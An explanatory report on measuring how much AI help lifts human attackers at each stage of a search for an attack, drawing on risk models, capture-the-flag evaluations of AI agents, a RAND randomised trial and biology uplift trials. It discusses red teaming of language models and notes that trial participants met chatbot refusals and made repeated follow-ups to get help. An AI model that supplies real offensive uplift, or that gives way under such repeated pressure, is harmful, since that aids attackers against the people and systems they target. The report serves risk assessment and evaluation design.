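# Which stages of a search for an attack benefit when human attackers have AI help

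## The stages of a search for an attack and how help is measured

Adversarial search means looking for an input, or a series of actions, that makes a target fail in a way the attacker wants. The target may be a program, a company's network or an AI model. Criminals and spies carry out these searches, and so do security staff who hope to find a weakness first. Many of them now have help from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can explain unfamiliar code, write scripts and, with the right tools, run them. It is hard to express in one number how much the models add to what a person could do without them, because a search has several stages and the people searching differ greatly in skill.

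### Four stages of a search

A toy lock has three dials, each numbered 0 to 9. It opens for any combination that obeys a secret rule, which the player has to work out. At the start, the player knows only that 2-4-6 works.

Ideation means deciding where to look and what kind of weakness to try. The player might suspect that the rule is about even numbers, equal steps between the digits, or the order of the digits. Variant generation means producing many versions of a chosen approach. A player who favours equal steps writes out 1-3-5, 3-5-7, 4-6-8 and so on. Iterative refinement means trying something and using the result to change the next attempt. If 1-3-5 opens the lock, the player can rule out even numbers. If 1-2-7 also opens it, the player can rule out equal steps, and if 6-4-2 fails, the rule may be about order.

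Validation means checking that an apparent success is real, and it is easy to skip. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A player who thinks the numbers must rise in equal steps may try only 3-5-7 and 4-6-8, see the lock open both times, and accept the wrong rule. A careful player also tries combinations that should fail, and checks that the lock isn't simply broken. Attackers can be misled by apparent successes too. A program may crash in a way that is no use to an intruder, and an AI model that seems to have revealed a password may have made it up.

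The stages overlap. A surprising result during refinement can suggest an entirely new idea, and so can the dull work of writing out variants. People who look for software flaws tend to repeat a cycle of learning how the program works, listing the parts an outsider can reach, and trying inputs. Researchers also divide the work into different stages. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a paper on teams that look for software flaws, takes an earlier list of phases and adds a step for choosing the target, which counts as ideation under the definition above.

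Hardly any study set out to measure these four stages. Researchers report results under their own headings. Matching a heading to a stage is an interpretation, and readers need to see it each time so that they can dispute it. For example, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divide gains into "onboarding" and "execution" in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, and either could involve any of the four stages.

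*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from a neighbouring field, comes closer to measuring help at separate stages. It tested whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and it separated help in writing a plan from help in revising one. Some participants planned with the model from the start. Others planned with only a search engine, and some of them returned for another session to revise their plans with the model. Comparing the two groups' first-session plans gives the effect on planning from scratch, and comparing each returning participant's two plans gives the effect on revision.

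Even this design fits the stages only loosely. The researchers assigned the type of weapon and the target, so planning "from scratch" left out much of the ideation. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement from revision may come partly from having a second session to think.

### Attack chains, competitions and red teams

Security specialists more often divide an attack by how far the intruder has got. An attack chain is the ordered series of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, work with a well-known version that has seven links:

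- reconnaissance, or studying the target
- weaponization, or preparing the harmful file or message
- delivery
- exploitation, where the flaw lets the attacker in
- installation of something that keeps the way in open
- command and control, or steering the compromised machine from outside
- actions on objectives, such as stealing documents

A search can take place inside any of these links, so the chain and the four stages divide the same work differently. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind list real cases of attackers using AI, and they classify both brainstorming for a publicity campaign and adding a function to existing malicious code as weaponization. The brainstorming is ideation, while the coding looks more like variant generation. A finding that AI helps with weaponization would therefore not show which of these two stages it helps.

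Much of the evidence on human attackers comes from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), which are hacking contests where solving a security puzzle reveals a secret text, the flag, that earns points. CTFs date back to the DEF CON hacker conference in the mid-1990s, and universities and companies now use them to teach and test skills (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *AI In Cybersecurity Education*). In the "Jeopardy" format, players solve separate puzzles, while in the attack-defence format, teams attack one another's services and protect their own. Puzzles are usually labelled by type, such as cryptography, web applications or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code).

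The design of a CTF limits what it can measure. Each puzzle is built to be solvable, and its label indicates what sort of weakness to expect, so the organisers have done part of the ideation before the player starts. A matching flag then settles most of the validation. CTF results are therefore better evidence about the middle of a search than about its start or end. A correct flag also doesn't show how the player got it. Xi and colleagues, who run a contest for players with AI help, gave credit for a flag only if the team's logs contained the steps that led to it. Nobody defends the target in the puzzle format either, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues want future tests to close this gap (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026).

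Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* in its glossary as an authorised group that imitates a possible adversary's attack on an organisation to improve its security. AI developers now use the term more narrowly. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from that year's DEF CON that "AI red-teaming" mostly meant testing a language model with prompts, while people with a security background still associated red teaming with breaking into networks. The two tasks require different skills, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

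Validation was a large part of the work at one red-teaming event at the same conference. Because a model's answers vary at random, participants had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad output. Judges then spent the whole weekend assessing every submitted report by hand.

### Chatbots, agents and scripts

AI help comes in several forms. In chatbot assistance, a person asks a model for advice and carries out the steps. An agent is a model that runs tools, reads the results and chooses its own next step. An agent may work under a person who intervenes when needed, or alone from start to finish.

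Xi and colleagues sort contest entries in a similar way. "Human-in-the-loop" players ran the tools themselves and adjusted their prompts as they went, which is essentially chatbot assistance. In "autonomous" entries, people could start, stop or watch the agent but could not guide it while it worked. "Hybrid" teams shared the work with an agent and had to document each handover. These entries are closest to an agent under supervision, though the label covers anything from helping a stuck agent once to working with it constantly.

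The boundaries are less clear in practice. Sperisen and colleagues, at the research institute RAND, ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on a set of puzzles, using prompts with no meaningful security knowledge in them. A person only supervised, stepping in to get around processes that had hung, and contributed no ideas. This hardly matters when measuring help to a novice, since anyone who can install the agent gets its full ability. It does matter for an expert, because we can't tell from the agent's score alone whether the two together would do better than either by itself.

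Scripted automation is much older and needs no AI. A script follows fixed instructions. On the toy lock, it would try all 1,000 combinations and record which ones opened it, without inferring the rule. A language model can also propose what to try and interpret unexpected results. Real testing often combines the two. CSET describes frameworks that automate the tedious work of sending a model the same prompt many times, but notes that they cannot decide which kinds of failure to look for.

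Unskilled attackers, known as "script kiddies", have long borrowed scripts from better programmers. Sperisen and colleagues observed that an agent can now write such scripts on demand. An apparent gain from AI help with variant generation may therefore come from automation in general, unless the people without AI had ordinary scripts and a search engine.

### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with AI help and what comparable people achieve without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, and criticises organisations' inconsistent use of the word. A RAND paper applied it to any rise in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the change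 from one model version to the next. The word is probably too established to drop, but the objections are fair, because a measured uplift can be zero or negative, and it means little unless researchers state what they compared.

Researchers express uplift as a difference in percentage points, as a ratio, or as time saved. Suppose that 2 of 100 people solve a hard puzzle without AI, and 6 of another 100, equally skilled, solve it with AI. The success rate is 4 percentage points higher with AI, or three times as high. On an easier puzzle, success might rise from 40% to 60%, which is a gain of 20 points but a ratio of only 1.5. AI therefore helps more with the hard puzzle when uplift is measured as a ratio, but more with the easier one when it is measured in percentage points.

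Time can give a different result from both of these measures. Suppose the two people who solved the hard puzzle unaided took three hours each. With AI, equally skilled people take two hours each, and four others who would have failed alone take five. Nobody is worse off, yet the average time among those who finished has risen from three hours to four. Any comparison of speed that leaves out the people who never finished can be distorted in this way, including the one that Aguirre and colleagues report.

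*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials in medicine, recommends giving an effect both in percentage points and as a ratio, because doctors and lay people tend to overestimate it when they see only the ratio. It also notes that a large ratio on a rare outcome may not matter much for public health. For attacks, how much it matters depends on how many people try. A rise from 2% to 6% on the hard puzzle means 400 more successes if 10,000 people attempt it, but only one more if 25 do. The figures also need a margin of error, because with 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 4 solvers.

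A reported ratio may also be an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure instead of successes per attempt and always makes a gain look larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices with a language model were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without one. In the same trial, adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a gain of some 12 points and a plain ratio closer to 3.5. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since the margin of error given with it is for an odds ratio. Averaging ratios over many puzzles can also distort the result, because a single puzzle that almost nobody solves unaided may dominate the average.

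### Novices, experts and speed

The same gain in points can have very different effects depending on who makes it. When AI raises a novice's ability, more people can attack. When it raises an expert's ability, attacks that nobody could manage before may become possible. When it raises only an expert's speed, the same people can carry out the same kinds of attacks more often or against more targets. Rodriguez and colleagues call it "capability uplift" when better skills let more people launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" when attacks gain in scale and speed. Neither term fits very well when an expert becomes able to do something new.

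A single test rarely measures all of this. Experts who already solve nearly every puzzle can barely improve their scores, even if AI halves their working time. A puzzle hard enough to challenge them may be too hard for any novice to solve, with or without help. "Expert" can also refer to different levels of skill. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* distinguishes journeymen, who routinely modify a target to expose more of it, from masters, who can also alter or build the tools.

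A small gain for skilled people may be more serious than a larger gain for less skilled people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of a different kind of threat, says that states and equally well-resourced groups are likely to gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level. But even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for them, it says, because they have specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment. The review recommends separate figures for each group of users, and warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work.

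People with different levels of skill also use AI help differently. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the model and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied, delegated and checked the output only superficially. The sample is small, and the participants weren't attacking anything. But if attackers behave the same way, AI help could raise a novice's score without making the novice any better at validation.

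## Models of where help should matter most

Help is worth most at the point of a search where an attacker is stuck, which may differ between novices and experts. Simple arithmetic makes this more precise, and two groups of researchers have applied versions of it to real kinds of attack.

### Chains of steps

Suppose an attack requires three steps to succeed. The attacker picks a workable weakness with probability 0.3, builds a working attempt with probability 0.5, and gets it past the target's defences with probability 0.1. Each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. The attack's chance of success is the product, 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

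Doubling any of the three figures doubles the product to 3%, but the lower figures have more room to rise. Perfect help with the 0.5 step brings the product to 3%, and perfect help with the 0.3 step brings it to 5%. Raising the weakest step from 0.1 to only 0.5 brings it to 7.5%. The 0.3 step is then the weakest, so further help should go there.

This shows where help could matter most, but not whether AI can provide it. For example, if the third step is weak because the target keeps its important machines on a separate network, good advice may not change much. The weakest step also varies from person to person, so help with writing code could greatly improve a novice's chances but do almost nothing for a professional programmer.

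The calculation changes if the attacker has two routes through the same step and needs only one. When the routes succeed independently with probabilities A and B, the step succeeds with probability A + B − AB. If one route already works 90% of the time, improving the other from 10% to 50% only raises the step's chance of success from 91% to 95%.

Multiplying the steps' success rates can also mislead when those rates are correlated. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each works 90% of the time against the half of targets with poor security and 10% of the time against the rest. On average each step works half the time, which suggests a 25% chance of getting through both. The real figure is 41%, because a target that is weak at the first step is usually weak at the second. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts,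 says that most current risk models assume independence and rarely justify it. Checking that assumption is hard work, because even ten quantities make 45 pairs.

### Many attempts, few ideas

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In this model, AI that reduces the effort each attempt takes could make a method effective even if it rarely works on a single try.

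Fifty variants of one idea are not independent, though. Suppose that 70% of ideas never work in any version, and that the average chance of success per attempt is still 2%. Variants of the workable ideas must then succeed about 6.7% of the time (0.02 ÷ 0.3). An attacker who picks one idea and tries fifty variants has a 30% chance of picking a workable one and, if it is workable, a 97% chance that at least one variant succeeds. The overall chance of success is therefore about 29%.

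Another fifty variants would raise the chance of success to just under 30%, and no number of variants could take it above 30%, because only 30% of ideas are workable. Better ideation that doubled this share to 60% would instead raise the chance to 58%. The attacker can also exceed the 30% limit by spreading the attempts over more ideas. Five ideas with ten variants each succeed about 56% of the time, and fifty separate ideas bring the chance back to 64%.

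The cap matters most to someone who wants to break into one particular target. A criminal who attacks thousands of firms may care more about the total number of successes, and fifty attempts with a 2% chance each produce one success on average, whether they rely on one idea or several. Relying on one idea only makes the total vary more, so it is usually zero and sometimes three or four.

The biggest weakness of these calculations is that they assume each attempt is independent of the ones before it. In iterative refinement, an attacker uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. A lock with three dials of ten digits each shows how much difference such feedback can make. Thirty different guesses have a 3% chance of opening it, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, thirty tries are always enough.

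An attacker can learn even from plain failures. In the example with hopeless ideas, ten failed variants raise the chance that the idea is hopeless from 70% to 82%, which is a reason to try something else. Failures can also hurt the attacker, because defenders may notice them and block whoever is causing them.

Making more attempts also makes validation harder. Suppose the attacker's check wrongly accepts one failure in ten. Fifty attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, would then produce about one real success and five false ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

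### Looking for expensive phases

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their 2025 framework around bottlenecks, but they looked at the resources an attack requires rather than probability. They considered the time, labour and specialist knowledge that each phase demands, and how hard it is to repeat against more targets. They argued that the main danger is that AI could make easy the phases that used to be too demanding for less capable attackers.

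The less time each attempt takes, the more attempts an attacker can make. If an attempt takes eight hours of research and two hours of delivery, an attacker with 120 hours can make 12 attempts. Halving the research time raises that to 20, while removing the delivery time altogether raises it only to 15.

The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with incident databases and the views of outside experts. They say they chose seven typical attack chains from these sources, but they list only six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic between two parties, SQL injection (an attack on a website's database) and zero-day attacks (which use a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

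They then listed the bottlenecks for each type. For phishing, these were researching the target, preparing the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it. For zero-day attacks, they included finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit and using it before a fix came out. Finding an unknown flaw involves a lot of ideation and refinement. For malware, the bottleneck is evading detection, where a supply of fresh variants should be more useful. Matching bottlenecks to stages in this way is an interpretation.

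The 12,000 cases are good evidence of what attackers wanted help with, but much weaker evidence that the help worked. The researchers also favoured attack types they expected AI to make easier, so it isn't surprising that they found potential for AI in all of them.

To test the bottlenecks, they commissioned 50 new challenges, 18 of which were variants of the other 32. An agent running an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash could issue up to 30 commands per attempt. It solved 12 of the 50: both of the trivial challenges, 6 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. By type of skill, it solved:

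- 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and covering tracks
- 30% of those on developing malware
- 11% of those on reconnaissance
- 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities

This ranking of phases partly reflects the length of the tasks. The researchers say the detection challenges usually needed shorter sequences of exact commands, and the agent often got commands wrong. It also tended to fall back on generic strategies or loop through slight variations of the same one. As in the fifty-variants problem, the agent had many versions to try but too few ideas.

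The agent worked without a human, so none of these figures measures uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed comparing how long a task takes with and without AI, but their published results are solve rates.

They concluded that the AI of the time gave attackers more speed and scale rather than disruptive new abilities, and that other evaluations had paid too little attention to evading detection and keeping access to a compromised machine. The scores are now out of date. Only months later, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described a significant increase in "cyber uplift" over earlier Gemini models. By July 2026, the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) was reporting that AI models had begun to outgrow the existing tests of hacking ability.

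### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also quantifies the harm, using nine risk models that range from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

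One of these models, published in detail, covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Without AI, nine steps of an attack have an uncertain outcome, each with an estimated 50% to 90% chance of success. Multiplied together, these give an attempt a 6.4% chance of succeeding. Ten gangs each making 200 attempts a year, at about $0.8 million of damage per success, would cause about $102 million of harm a year.

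The weakest step in this chain is execution, or getting malicious code to run. Its success rate is 50%, well above the 0.1 in the earlier example, so perfect help there would only double the overall success rate. Large gains would require improving several steps at once.

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers asked experts how likely each step would be to succeed if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine security experts answered for this scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instead prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

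The simulated experts also gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The table shows their most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. "Late-2025 AI" refers to the best benchmark results the researchers used at the time, and the last column is for a hypothetical AI model that can solve even the hardest tasks they chose.

| Step | Without AI | With late-2025 AI | With benchmarks solved |
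|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting in) | 60% (25–90) | 66% (18–93) | 77% (25–92) |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 50% (20–90) | 61% (10–92) | 60% (23–90) |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 70% (25–90) | 76% (18–95) | 82% (26–95) |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 65% (50–80) | 70% (45–86) | 71% (46–89) |
| Impact (locking the files) | 80% (60–90) | 82% (69–93) | 84% (69–95) |

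Execution, the weakest step, improves the most with late-2025 AI. The gains are modest, but they compound. If the other four steps stay the same, multiplying the most likely values gives an overall chance of success of about 10%, up from 6.4%.

The uncertainty ranges are far wider than the estimated gains from AI. At the first three steps, the range with late-2025 AI contains the entire range without it. In the researchers' full simulation, which carries the uncertainty through every step, the chance of a successful attack ranges from 0.4% to 15%, and yearly harm ranges from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

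Across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues report in their summary that execution, impact and initial access had the most uplift. Their detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. This list says little about where help matters most because, to save effort, the researchers did not ask for new estimates at steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. In the ransomware scenario, that left only these five technical steps and the negotiation over payment to re-estimate.

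The list also provides little evidence about ideation. In the ransomware scenario, studying the target and gathering tools both have a fixed success rate of 100%, because an attack can't begin without them. Murray and colleagues expect AI to improve the quality of this early work, but any benefit can appear only in later steps. Better target selection, for example, could appear in the results as better initial access.

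Total risk rose with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change in risk. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract more police attention and need more infrastructure, however quickly AI could prepare them.

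In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which lowered the averages, so the fall is poor evidence that AI makes skilled attackers less effective.

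### What expert estimates can support

Human experts answered only for the ransomware scenario, while simulated experts answered for all nine. In that scenario, the two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes as much as 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

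The human experts also disagreed with one another. Some thought an AI model that could keep working through long problems would help a great deal with lateral movement, while others worried that the trial and error would set off alarms. The benchmarks were a poor fit for some questions. For example, the experts had to use an AI model's results on Cybench, which has cryptography puzzles but no negotiation, to estimate whether victims would pay.

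*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, which experts on biological weapons lack. This advantage is smaller for individual steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues found little public information on how often each step succeeds, since attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

Estimates like these are still useful because they make assumptions explicit, so that a critic can dispute the 50% for execution instead of arguing about "AI risk" in general. They can also cover AI models that don't exist yet, and attackers such as state spies whom no researcher could recruit for a trial. But they can't confirm that AI has raised anyone's success at any step, because the experts predicted that effect rather than observing it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though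 they think the comparisons can help with setting priorities. Even the ranking needs caution because of how they selected the steps.

Refinement remains the hardest stage to represent. Murray and colleagues asked for one overall probability per step, even where an attacker would repeat the step many times and learn from each try. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a broader use of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how one uncertain quantity affects another. These can include the defender's measures and be updated with new evidence. But standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, as Jackson and colleagues note, so they cannot represent an attacker's cycle of trying, learning and trying again.

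Jackson and colleagues also expect the baseline to become harder to establish, because as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, there will be fewer recent attacks made without it to compare against. Researchers may then be able to estimate uplift only by recruiting people and giving AI to some of them.

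## A randomised trial of AI help for less skilled attackers

RAND ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, which wanted to know how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre and colleagues set security challenges for 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026, and published the results in May 2026. According to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), trials of how AI access changes human performance increasingly inform decisions about governing and deploying advanced models.

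### Three attacks, with and without a chatbot

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had access to AI, and the other half, the control group, did not. The two groups should therefore have been about equally skilled and determined, so any difference in their results too large to be luck must come from the AI access.

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three attack chains, one easier than the other two, each with a series of questions for participants to work through. The available AI models, which participants used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sperisen and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the trial, report that participants had eight hours to work on the challenges.

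Aguirre and colleagues sorted participants into tiers by skill. Below, "novices" are the least skilled, and "technical participants" are fairly advanced computer users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Neither group represents professional hackers, so the trial can't show whether AI helps the people behind the most sophisticated attacks.

As in other capture-the-flag puzzles, the questions probably did some of the ideation for the participants, and nobody defended the targets.

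### Completed attacks

AI access made no clear difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated gains were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

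That is different from finding that AI had no effect. Imagine a trial with 40 novices in each group, about half of whom succeed. These numbers are only illustrative, although 157 people divided evenly into two groups and two tiers would come to about 39 in each. The standard error of the gap between the groups, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.112, or 11.2 percentage points.

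The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 22 points. If the observed gap is 18 points, the true effect could be anywhere from −4 to +40 points. This range includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant, but the data fit a gain of 35 points as well as a gain of 1 point.

If AI truly raises success by 18 points, a trial of this size would find a significant effect only a little more than a third of the time. Any significant result would exaggerate the effect, because gaps below about 22 points fall short of significance. To detect the effect four times out of five, researchers would need almost 120 people in each group, or almost 1,600 if the true effect were 5 points.

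The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain. In the same illustrative trial, with 40 people in each of four groups, the difference between an 18-point gain and a 5-point gain is 13 points, with a margin of error of about 31 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence that novices gain more "limited". They note that this finding fits other studies in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers. Those studies are probably a better reason to believe it than the trial's figures.

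Even if the difference is real, it may have arisen because technical participants had less room to improve on the easiest chain. For example, if their success rate rose from 85% to 90%, AI would have prevented a third of their failures. If the novices' rate rose from 40% to 58%, AI would have prevented 30% of theirs. The novices would have gained far more in percentage points, even though AI prevented a similar share of failures in both groups.

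The harder chains have the opposite problem, because hardly anyone completed them. They still provide the trial's firmest result, which is that chatbots did not greatly increase novices' success on these chains. If chatbots had enabled even a quarter of novices to complete a hard chain, a group of 40 would have had about ten successes. A small effect is harder to rule out. If AI gave each novice a 7% chance of finishing, a group of 40 would still have no finishers about one time in eighteen.

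So the chatbots of 2025 did not enable many beginners to carry out a difficult attack in a day, though they may well have helped beginners with an easy one.

### Speed among those who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant.

Both ratios leave out everyone who failed, so they understate the gain if AI enabled some slower people to finish. They could also overstate it if the few people in the AI group who finished happened to be unusually skilled.

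A fairer method includes everyone in the average and records anyone who doesn't finish as taking the full time allowed. In the earlier example of a hard puzzle, AI raised the number of solvers from 2 in 100 to 6, but their average time rose from three hours to four. With this method and an eight-hour limit, the average falls from 7.90 hours to 7.76. The improvement is only about eight minutes, but the average now moves in the right direction.

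### Onboarding and execution

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, where AI would improve performance on all the tasks.

Neither term corresponds to a stage of the search. Onboarding is better understood as becoming able to search at all. A beginner at the start of a chain may not know what a tool is for (ideation), how to vary a command (variant generation), what an error message means (iterative refinement) or whether the answer on the screen is right (validation). A chatbot can help with all four.

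It is also hard to tell onboarding from execution by looking at which questions people passed. Take a chain of four equally hard questions, where people must pass each one before attempting the next. Without AI, novices have a 30% chance of passing any question they reach, and AI raises this to 40% every time. This is pure execution uplift by construction. The share of all novices who pass each question would be:

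| Question | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Second | 9% | 16% | 7 |
| Third | 2.7% | 6.4% | 3.7 |
| Fourth | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.8 |

The absolute gain is largest at the first question and then shrinks, which is the pattern that onboarding is supposed to explain. Here it shrinks because so few people are left, even though AI helps equally throughout. As a ratio, the gain grows from 1.3 at the first question to about 3 at the last, whereas with onboarding alone it would stay the same after the first question. Researchers could use that difference to tell the two explanations apart, but only if enough people reached the later questions to measure the ratio.

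Comparing only the people who reached a given question does not solve the problem, because AI changes who gets there. Imagine 100 novices in each group, 20 of whom have used similar tools before. These 20 always pass the first question. Of the other 80, 20 pass it without AI and 60 pass it with AI. At the second question, the 20 with experience pass 80% of the time in both groups, while AI raises the pass rate for the others from 20% to 40%. Yet the overall pass rate among those who reach the second question is 50% in both groups, so the comparison would show no benefit from AI.

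Without AI, 40 people reach the second question and 20 pass it. With AI, 80 reach it and 40 pass. The pass rate is 50% in both groups, so AI appears not to help with the second question, even though it doubled most people's chances of passing it. AI's help with onboarding can hide a real benefit in execution because it brings weaker people further along the chain.

Early questions in an attack chain may also be easier, because they often concern basic facts about the target. Difficulty affects how much difference help can make. A little advice can help many more novices pass a question that they would otherwise pass about half the time, but it may help hardly anyone with a question far beyond them.

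Motivation is harder to deal with, since everyone knew whether they had AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* points out that no placebo exists for a language model, so expectations can affect results in any trial like this. The AI group may have kept going because they expected to succeed, while the control group may have given up sooner because they were disappointed not to have AI. In that case, some of the uplift would come from the control group's disappointment.

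Increased motivation is still a real effect of AI help if it also keeps actual attackers from giving up. For this reason, Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. But a criminal who expects to be paid already has more reason to persist than a volunteer in a study, so the same encouragement might change the criminal's behaviour less.

A different design could separate these explanations. Researchers could give everyone the answers to the first questions and then randomly assign AI access for the rest, so that both groups start the later questions with the same mix of people. They could also put easy and hard questions at both ends of a chain and record how long people worked before giving up. Without these changes, the early gains are reasonable evidence that chatbots help beginners get started, but weak evidence that they help less later.

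### Refusals

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least one query. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or a fifth of everyone with AI access) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured how much chatbots with safeguards in place helped people. That is the right measure for someone who uses an ordinary commercial chatbot, but it may underestimate the help an attacker would get from a model that refuses nothing. The trial had no group with such a model for comparison.

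Comparing participants who were refused help with those who weren't would not show how much the safeguards mattered. People who got further into an attack probably made more obviously harmful requests, so they had more chances to be refused. Refusals could therefore correlate with success even if each refusal slowed the person down.

Refusals might also explain part of the onboarding pattern. A request for help breaking into a machine is more likely to trigger a safeguard than a harmless-looking request to explain how a network works. If models answered the early questions freely and refused more of the later ones, novices would gain most at the start even if the models were just as capable of answering the later questions. Counting the refusals at each question would test this.

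Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber abilities. This is difficult if chatbots help beginners mainly by teaching them the basics, because companies can't remove much of this help without also refusing people who are learning to defend computers.

### Two comparisons from biology

Two 2026 studies of novices in biology used AI models of roughly the same generation but had very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. The models ran without the safety classifiers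 that normally screen for dangerous requests, so this trial comes closer than RAND's to measuring how much the models could help without safeguards.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. As with RAND's harder chains, so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

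Hong and colleagues also tracked partial progress. People with AI started more of the tasks, and they had a higher completion rate than people without AI on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

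The early progress resembles the onboarding that Aguirre and colleagues describe, and is ambiguous in the same way. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, which is some evidence against motivation as the cause here. People with AI also came to think it was helping them less as the weeks went on, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The laboratory task of growing cells also shows how much the size of a trial matters. In that task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, but this 13.5-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also compared speed on the task, using a method that accounts for people who never finished, and found that the AI group succeeded about six days earlier.

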